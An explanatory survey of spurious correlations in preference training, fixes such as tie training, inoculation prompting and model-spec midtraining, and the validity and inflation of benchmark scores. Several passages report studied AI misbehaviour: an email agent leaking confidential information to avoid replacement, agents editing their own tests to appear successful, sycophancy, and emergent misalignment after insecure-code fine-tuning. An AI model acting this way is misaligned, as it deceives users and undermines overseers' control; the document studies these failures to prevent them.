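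They advise developers to calculate K for their own data and choose the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In a trial, this did at least as well as two ways of averaging over benchmarks on five of eight datasets. Following this advice made little difference compared with always using group DRO, which had the best average over all the benchmarks. It gained at most 2.2 points and lost 3.6 points on one dataset. Group DRO, reweighting and resampling were among the few methods that did consistently well.

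All three criteria require group labels, so a developer can use them to check a benchmark for a known shortcut, but not to tell whether a method removes one that nobody has identified.

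## How are language models steered between lessons that fit the same data?

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good behaviour. Some are demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good response. Others are preferences, which pair a prompt with two responses and record which one a person or another model judged better. Good responses in such data tend to be longer, more agreeable and more successful-looking than bad ones, so a model that learned only to produce long, agreeable answers would fit much of the data.

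Developers commonly use two methods to train language models on preferences between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a copy of the model from before this training.

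### Wrong lessons from correct labels

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns to pursue something that accompanied the intended goal in training, and continues to pursue it when doing so no longer achieves that goal. This can happen even when the labels are correct. Suppose annotators always choose the better of two answers, and the better answer is usually longer. A model that learns to write long answers has misgeneralised. If the annotators instead choose the longer answer even when it is worse, the labels are wrong, and a model that writes long answers has fitted them correctly. Researchers call this fault in the labels reward misspecification.

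More careful annotators can correct wrong labels, but they cannot prevent goal misgeneralisation if quality and length are still correlated in the data. Real datasets probably contain both problems, since annotators who mostly reward quality may also like length a little.

A correlation between good answers and apparent success could be more dangerous than one between good answers and length. When a model can only answer questions, giving a good answer is usually the best way to look successful. An agent that can edit its own tests can also look successful by changing them, so the correlation may fail just as the model becomes more capable.

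*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports that reward models favour long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models trained on preferences favoured longer responses regardless of quality, agreed with users' beliefs or overused numbered lists. These studies establish that the biases exist, but not how large they are in the newest models. Finding a bias towards length also does not show whether the annotators liked long answers or the model learned the wrong thing from their choices.

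### Does more data help?

Moya and colleagues asked whether a model would stop relying on spurious features if it had unlimited preference data. They describe each response by a list of features, some core and some spurious. For each pair, Δφ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and θ is the change that training makes to the model's weights. DPO minimises the average of

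−log σ(m), where m = βθ·Δφ and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The margin m measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- Changing only the spurious features of a response would not change the annotators' preference.
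- Margins stay small, so a straight line is a good approximation to σ.

With one core and one spurious feature, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (V_c μ_s − C μ_c) / (V_c V_s − C²).

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average differences in the core and spurious features between preferred and rejected responses, V_c and V_s are the averages of the squared differences, and C is the average of their product. According to the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either μ_s or C is nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the terms in the numerator happen to cancel. Dataset size does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data from the same source does not change the weight. The proof is for DPO, but reward models in RLHF usually have the same loss, with the difference between two scores as the margin, so the argument also applies to a reward model whose score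 is a weighted sum of fixed features.

A model can learn to favor longer answers even when annotators care only about quality. In an invented example, half the pairs have answers of equal length, and the better one leads by 2 units of quality. In the other half, the better answer leads by 1 unit of quality and is 1 unit longer. If annotators choose the better answer 60% of the time in every pair, the log-odds of their choice are always ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The model can match this only by weighting quality and length equally, at about 0.20 per unit, so that the extra length makes up for the smaller lead in quality.

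However, the terms in the numerator can cancel for a good reason. Suppose the annotators find larger differences in quality easier to judge and choose the better answer 69% of the time when it leads by 2 units. The log-odds of choosing it are then 0.81 for those pairs and 0.41 for the others, so a weight of 0.41 on quality fits both, and length gets no weight. These annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption in preference learning, in which the log-odds of choosing an answer are proportional to its lead in quality.

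Training on correct labels therefore does not always put weight on a spurious feature such as length. Length gets weight only if adding it to a weighted sum of the core features helps predict the annotators' choices. This agrees with Bombari and Mondelli's result for plain regression. Real annotators are unlikely to follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so spurious features may still often get weight, but how much they get depends on how the annotators depart from the model.

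Making preferred and rejected answers equally long on average would not always solve the problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that a model can still put weight on style if style correlates with content, even when the average difference in style is zero. In the formula, if μ_s is zero while C and μ_c are positive, the spurious weight is negative, so the model would penalise length.

A spurious weight does harm only when the correlation changes. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network with DPO and tested it on pairs where the correlation was reversed. It chose the better response about 25% of the time, worse than guessing, and its accuracy stayed near that level as they added more training data of the same kind.

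### Training on ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses to the data and labels them so that each response wins half the time. If a pair appears once in each order, its total loss is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m),

which is lowest when m = 0. At that point the loss is 1.39. With a margin of 2, the order that the model favours lowers the loss by 0.57, but the opposite order raises it by 1.43. The slope of the total is tanh(m/2), so training pushes the margin towards zero from either side and stops there.

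The responses in a tied pair are equally good, so their core features contribute nothing to the margin. Training can therefore shrink the margin only by reducing the weight on other features that differ between the responses, and nobody has to name those features. Ordinary pairs are still necessary because the model cannot learn from ties alone to prefer a better answer to a worse one.

The effect depends on how many ties there are and how much the responses in them differ. In a simple case, suppose ordinary pairs make up a share α of the data, and the average squared spurious difference is v in ordinary pairs and v_tie in ties. The spurious weight then falls to at most

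αv / (αv + (1 − α)v_tie)

of its original size. If a quarter of the data are ties and v_tie is five times v, this is 37.5%. In the neural-network experiment, making a quarter of the data ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%, given enough data.

Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Features such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees were correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it. The table gives the share of correct choices.

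| Correlation in the test | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Removed | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

These ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality that differed strongly in the irrelevant features. Adding the same number of ties that differed less in those features raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to only 77%, so extra data alone does not explain the improvement to 87%.

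In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) examined which ties help most. The model learns nothing from a tie it already treats as equal, which has a margin of zero, so they selected the ties with the largest margins. On another version of the hotel task, training on 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In a second task, the safer of two responses usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Test accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

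Selecting ties by margin doesn't require knowing the spurious features. But the researchers created the ties in these experiments by replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis, so they had to know which features were spurious. They leave open how to construct reliable ties from ordinary preference data.

The main objection to tie training is that someone still has to recognise equally good answers. In the hotel task, a formula gave each hotel's quality, but a hurried annotator might call a blunt, correct answer and a friendly, slightly worse one equally good. Training would then push their margin to zero by giving friendliness just enough weight to offset the difference in quality. Annotators who take more time can produce better ties, but those ties will not correct errors that careful annotators also make. Small random mistakes matter less, and Moya and colleagues expect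 near-ties to work about as well as exact ones.

### Which feature does a model learn?

Experiments from 2026 tested whether anyone can predict which of two features a model will learn when the features always occur together in training. In one, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish code with Spanish text from English prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language.

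They repeated the test with pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating. The difference between two features' strengths, s_A − s_B, estimates how strongly the classifier will follow A over B, in log-odds. Strengths calculated from the other pairs predicted which feature the classifier would follow in 92.4% of the pairs.

Features that affect a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore learn some other property that the lies in its training data happened to share. In a model with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness was stronger, but most safety-related features remained weak.

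A single number does not always predict which feature a model learns. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy. These results are provisional because AI tools did much of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail. Most of the experiments involved classifiers, not assistants.

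The researchers then used the training prompt to name the feature they wanted, for example by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained. This usually made fine-tuned classifiers rely more on that feature. It had little effect on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal representation of a passage as input. Naming a feature therefore changed the model's answer with little change to how it represented the passage.

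### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in its training prompts to show the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers told the model during this training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed that instruction after training, the model very rarely behaved badly in unrelated conversations.

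The instruction already accounts for the bad training responses, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in other contexts. Similarly, the bias-only model in a product of experts accounts for the shortcut during training, and developers discard it afterwards.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes this as a difference between levels of a trait. If the prompt already produces the level of the unwanted trait that training rewards, training has little left to increase. The prompt should not also produce the wanted trait, because the model still has to learn that from the data. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training led to less of it afterwards, so developers can compare many prompts before training, using little compute.

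Finding a strong prompt can be difficult. In the emergent misalignment experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

The trained model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. In the experiment with insecure code, telling the model "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some extent. A developer who needs the model to behave well under hostile prompts would need another safeguard.

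### Explaining the reasons first

A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used specs to influence what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Between the model's main training and fine-tuning, they trained it on many generated documents that discussed the spec and the reasons behind it.

In the first test, the fine-tuning examples expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things or just a taste in cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B was first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art,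 transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

In a more realistic test, the model worked as a company's email agent. It discovered during its work that the company might replace it, and it had a chance to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking confidential information. The spec covered such situations, for example by explaining how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The table shows how often the model behaved harmfully, on average.

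| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither spec documents nor spec-based fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped less when the fine-tuning set was large. With enough fine-tuning data that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions then had almost no harmful behaviour, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit might not persist through extensive reasoning training.

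Other researchers have found smaller or less durable effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models and measured how much more the documents changed a model's values when cheese fine-tuning followed than when it did not. Of twelve comparisons, six showed a clear positive effect, one was borderline and five showed no clear effect. In some models, the documents made the answers more pro-American whether or not the model had learned the cheese preferences.

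Baines and colleagues roughly reproduced the results for the email agent, with a rate of 6% for Qwen2.5-32B. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning responses with ones that contradicted the spec, the rate rose to 31%. It was 65% without the spec documents, so they still helped. With 20% contradictory responses, the rate reached 67%, about the same as with neither kind of training.

They also built an artificial task in which a model assigns trading crews to jobs, either by following a charter that spreads the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. One version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, first read documents about the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples where both rules gave the same answer. In test cases where the rules gave different answers, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training examples with ones that favoured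 the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%.

A reasonable explanation for this sensitivity is that the other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so only the 164 distinguished them. The documents gave the model a default for ambiguous cases, and the contrary examples overrode it. This is still a practical problem, because large fine-tuning sets can easily contain a few per cent of mistaken or conflicting examples. The altered model also described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer could not have detected the change by asking about its values.

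Models don't always follow a rule stated in the documents. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained without the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and may not have used the best training methods. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports that the effects of such documents tend to disappear after reasoning training.

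### What each method needs from people

All these methods use information that the ambiguous examples do not contain, and they require different kinds of human judgment.

| Method | What someone must supply | A likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Equally good answers that differ in other ways | The judge mistakes a worse answer for an equal one |
| Naming the wanted feature | A description of that feature | A much stronger feature accompanies it |
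| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that produces the unwanted behaviour | The model refuses, or a similar prompt later revives the behaviour |
| Model spec midtraining | The intended values and the reasons for them | A few fine-tuning examples contradict them |

Suppose an assistant trains on conversations in which users are usually right, so accurate answers also tend to agree with the user. A developer who suspects that the assistant will learn to agree could add an instruction to the training prompts telling it to agree, or first train it on documents explaining why accuracy matters more than agreement. ACE, the method that trains several rules to disagree with one another, would need unlabelled conversations in which some users are wrong. Tie training could help even if nobody had thought of agreement as a risk, as long as some equally accurate answers differed in how agreeable they were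 and the annotators did not count agreeableness as quality.

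## What does a benchmark score measure?

To find out whether an assistant has learned to be accurate or only to agree, a developer has to measure its accuracy, usually with a benchmark. The score measures only how well the model did on certain questions under a certain scoring rule. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can reason, and inferring that from the score requires further assumptions.

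Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the reasoning from a benchmark score as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together imply an inference I. The narrowest inference is that the model would do about as well on new questions from the same source. Three assumptions are sufficient for it: the questions are independent of the model (for example, the model wasn't trained on them), they are independent random draws from one source, and there are enough of them. These assumptions do not show that a model with a high ImageNet score is good at classifying images in general.

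Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model did poorly at predicting how young people's lives would turn out. Before concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing features.

### From an ability to a number

Each step between a model's ability and its reported benchmark score can introduce an error. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks for language models, is an example. The master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how BBH's makers chose the tasks and how the OpenLLM Leaderboard scored models on them. The leaderboard was a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025.

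| Step | Choice made for BBH or the leaderboard | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater | "Hard for earlier models" does not describe an ability |
| Choice of tasks | Only tasks with over 100 examples and answers that are easy to check | Open-ended work is missing |
| Sample of items | Up to 250 random questions per task | Chance can produce small differences |
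| Answer key | One correct option, even for detecting sarcasm | The key may be wrong, or readers may reasonably disagree with it |
| Harness | The option letter to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer | The model cannot work through the problem in writing first |
| Scoring rule | Credit for each matching letter | Lucky guesses earn as much as knowledge |
| Average | One number for all tasks | Models with different strengths can get the same score |

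The limited number of questions alone leaves considerable uncertainty in a benchmark score. If a model answers 70% of 250 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 250), or 2.9 percentage points. If another model scores 74% and the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, as large as the difference itself. Comparing the models question by question can reduce this uncertainty, because both answered the same questions.

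Adding questions would not correct errors in the answer key. If the key were wrong for 10 of the 250 questions, a model that answered everything correctly would score 96%. A model could score higher only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

Guessing makes scores on different tasks hard to compare. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random from m options. Its expected score is

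k + (1 − k)/m.

A score of 60% then means that the model gets 20% of the answers right without guessing on the Boolean expressions task, which has two options, but 58% on Object counting, which has 19. The leaderboard adjusted scores before averaging them, to account for the difficulty of each task. Kearns found in earlier work that the task still significantly affected scores after this adjustment.

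The average is more informative about some tasks than others. Across thousands of models, scores on two tasks that involve recalling details from a list had a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation between Sports understanding and Web of lies was 0.11, so a model's score on one is a weak predictor of its score on the other.

### Kinds of validity

Psychologists face a similar problem, because they cannot observe intelligence or personality directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply several kinds of validity from psychology to language-model benchmarks. Five of them are:

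- Face validity is whether a test looks like a test of the ability. SNLI looks like a test of inference, yet a classifier could often find the right label without seeing the premise.
- Content validity is whether the tasks cover the important parts of the ability. The AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so it does not test calculation with larger ones.
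- Convergent validity is whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability. Models that do well on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, should also tend to do well on FrontierMath, a harder set.
- Discriminant validity is whether scores agree less with tests of other abilities. If MATH scores predicted scores on a history quiz as well as they predicted FrontierMath scores, they would be poor evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.
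- Criterion validity is whether scores agree with an accepted outcome outside the test. A medical exam would have it if models with higher scores also gave patients better advice, which someone would have to check in a trial.

A test that is valid for people can be less valid for language models. For example, a small change of wording can alter a language model's answer, but exams for people rarely ask the same question in several wordings.

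### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each article they kept, covering the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

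| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Chose at least some items because they were readily available | 39.3% |
| Used exact matching for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

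By these figures, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was widely agreed on. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 39.3% combines the 12.3% that relied entirely on readily available items with the 27.0% that relied on them partly, but elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

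Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They illustrate these with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer does not show which skill the model failed at. They suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring software evaluates, which would remove most of the arithmetic. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want its makers to explain how it relates to logical reasoning more broadly.

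### When the target is itself a proxy

A model can predict its target accurately and still fail at its purpose if the target is a poor proxy for what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year.

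The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Costs matched the predictions about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

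The algorithm did not use race as an input, but the mismatch arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the percentage of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

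The number of diagnosed conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because people who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. Among patients held out from training, they examined the 3% with the highest predictions from each model. The table shows each group's share of all patients' costs and chronic conditions, and the percentage of the group that was Black. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

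| Target in training | Share of total costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

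An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would also have passed a conventional check of construct validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true if the construct is use of care, but if the construct is need for care, comparing the scores with patients' health is itself a test of criterion validity, which the algorithm failed.

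### Does a benchmark have to measure a named ability?

Bean and colleagues want benchmark makers to define an ability before claiming to measure it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that benchmarks are scientifically valuable mainly for ranking models. His evidence includes ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. The main network designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. If rankings are this stable, a researcher can choose between two designs without first defining image classification.

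*Position* (2025), which opposes judging AI by tests made for people, accepts that benchmarks can rank models but adds that rankings are stable only when all the models train on the same data. The networks in the ImageNot comparison met this condition. Competing language models usually train on different data, and one may have seen more material resembling the test. The ImageNot result is therefore good evidence about network designs but weaker evidence about a leaderboard of finished language models.

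Rankings also depend on the target. The three health models rank in the order of the table, with the total-cost model first, when they are judged by the share of total costs they captured. The order reverses when they are judged by chronic conditions, even though all three trained on the same patients. A hospital would have to decide whether it cared about cost or illness before using either ranking.

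Another defence of benchmarks that don't name an ability is that their scores can predict other results. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model. From the weaker models' numbers, they predicted how well stronger models would do on more complex tasks, more accurately than they could from model size or computing power. Such a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows what the three numbers represent. But accurate prediction doesn't show that a score measures the right thing. The health algorithm predicted cost well, even though cost was not a fair measure of need.

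How much a benchmark needs to define depends on the claim its score is used to support. A stable ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two designs for the same task. A hospital also needs to know whether the best available model is good enough to use, which a ranking cannot show. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended claim, listing the conditions it requires, gathering evidence for and against them, and narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. For example, someone could report a ranking on GSM8K with few assumptions, but would need many more to claim that the top model reasons well.

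### Inferring abilities from many scores

Researchers can also look for abilities in the correlations between scores. A latent-factor model assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produce a model's scores on many benchmarks:

x = Lf + e.

Here x lists the scores, f the factors and e the errors specific to each benchmark. The loadings in L describe how strongly each factor affects each score. With one factor and standardised scores, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The method estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. If mathematics benchmarks load on one factor and history benchmarks on another, that is evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

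Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a single factor that affected every benchmark and explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. They called it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size, since larger models score higher on most tests. To check, Kearns examined 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard on 19 BBH tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

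Kearns then compared several factor models. In some, scores rise in a straight line with ability. In others, they follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate c and levels off at 100%, which amounts to replacing each score B with ln[(B − c)/(1 − B)]. Some also include an effect of the tested model's size, measured by the logarithm of its parameter count, on the factors. The percentages below are shares of the variation that the tasks have in common.

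| Curve | Size included | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% | 16% |
| S-shaped | No | 41% | 37% |
| S-shaped | Yes | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be an illusion. The table does not support this, because the dominant factor had already disappeared when the curve changed, before size was included. Including size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity by two standard criteria, but size still explained between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three largest factors. Even a factor closely linked to size could be an ability, since larger models may be more able.

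In the statistical model with the S-shaped curve and size, one factor mainly affected simple counting and parsing, another affected tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and a third affected problems that take several steps. Kearns chose these descriptions after seeing the loadings and did not test them on new data. All the tasks were multiple choice, so some of the shared variation could reflect skill with that format. Many models on the leaderboard were probably variants of one another, but Kearns left out only models with missing results. Ilić and Gignac had cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones.

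Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, fitting the prediction formula to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and testing it on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for a method like that of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for size alone. The new model did better than the second method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in their average errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from a single task.

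## How do scores rise without the ability they stand for?

A model's benchmark score can rise while the ability it is meant to measure stays the same. For example, the test questions may have been in the model's training data, its developer may have published only the best of several results, or the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring program. A model with an inflated score may still have the ability, just as a student who saw an exam in advance might have passed it anyway.

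### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on internet text, which includes many published benchmarks. When test questions or answers appear in the training data, researchers call it contamination. They can look for its effects by writing new questions that closely match the old ones and comparing scores on the two sets.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They had people write new problems without help from any language model, and kept 1,205 that matched GSM8K in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. They called the new set GSM1k. When other people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would have given 20%. In 15 minutes,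 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. A drop in nearly every model of a family is stronger evidence than a small drop in one model, because scores on two tests of this size can easily differ by 2 points through chance.

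Contamination probably explains only part of the drops. A model that has memorised a text gives it a high probability, and Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between the probability a model gave to GSM8K's problems and the size of its drop. But one of the models with the largest drops gave the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely fell, even though the models gave the problems a high probability and their training data contained a few of them. The researchers suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

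Even the models with inflated scores could do some of the mathematics. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Its developer is unlikely to have removed the test questions from only that model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

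Newer models have also seen test questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

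Developers often delete training texts that share long runs of words with a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that paraphrased questions can escape this filter. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Such a check covers only the tasks a team adds, not the text the underlying model was trained on earlier.

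### Practising for the test

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it the benchmark's questions, for example by training it on many other multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. They show that it can make comparisons between models misleading, though they don't consider it malpractice.

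Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of a set of questions with four options. One has practised the format and always turns what it knows into the right letter. The other manages this for only 70% of the answers it knows, and guesses on everything else. Their expected scores are

0.60 + 0.40/4 = 70% and 0.42 + 0.58/4 = 56.5%.

The 13.5-point gap reflects practice rather than knowledge. To correct for such differences, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it.

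Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this adjustment to scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Newer models had scored higher than older ones that used the same amount of computing power in their main training. After the adjustment, the relation between computing power and accuracy was the same in both groups. The newer models' lead was therefore not evidence of a better method of general training.

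Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report that the adjustment removed most cases of emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size, and that accuracy on MMLU started to rise at much smaller sizes. Either small models already knew more than their original scores showed, and practice corrected scores that had been too low, or they learned quickly from the practice material.

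Practice can also improve a model's score mostly on one test. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for the other tasks they tried. They also estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with public weights had together received 29.7%.

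### Publishing the best of many attempts

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates that score through luck. Suppose a developer has ten variants, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 500 questions. By the same formula as for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, each score has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points. If the variants' errors are unrelated, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

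70 + 1.54 × 2.05 = 73.2%.

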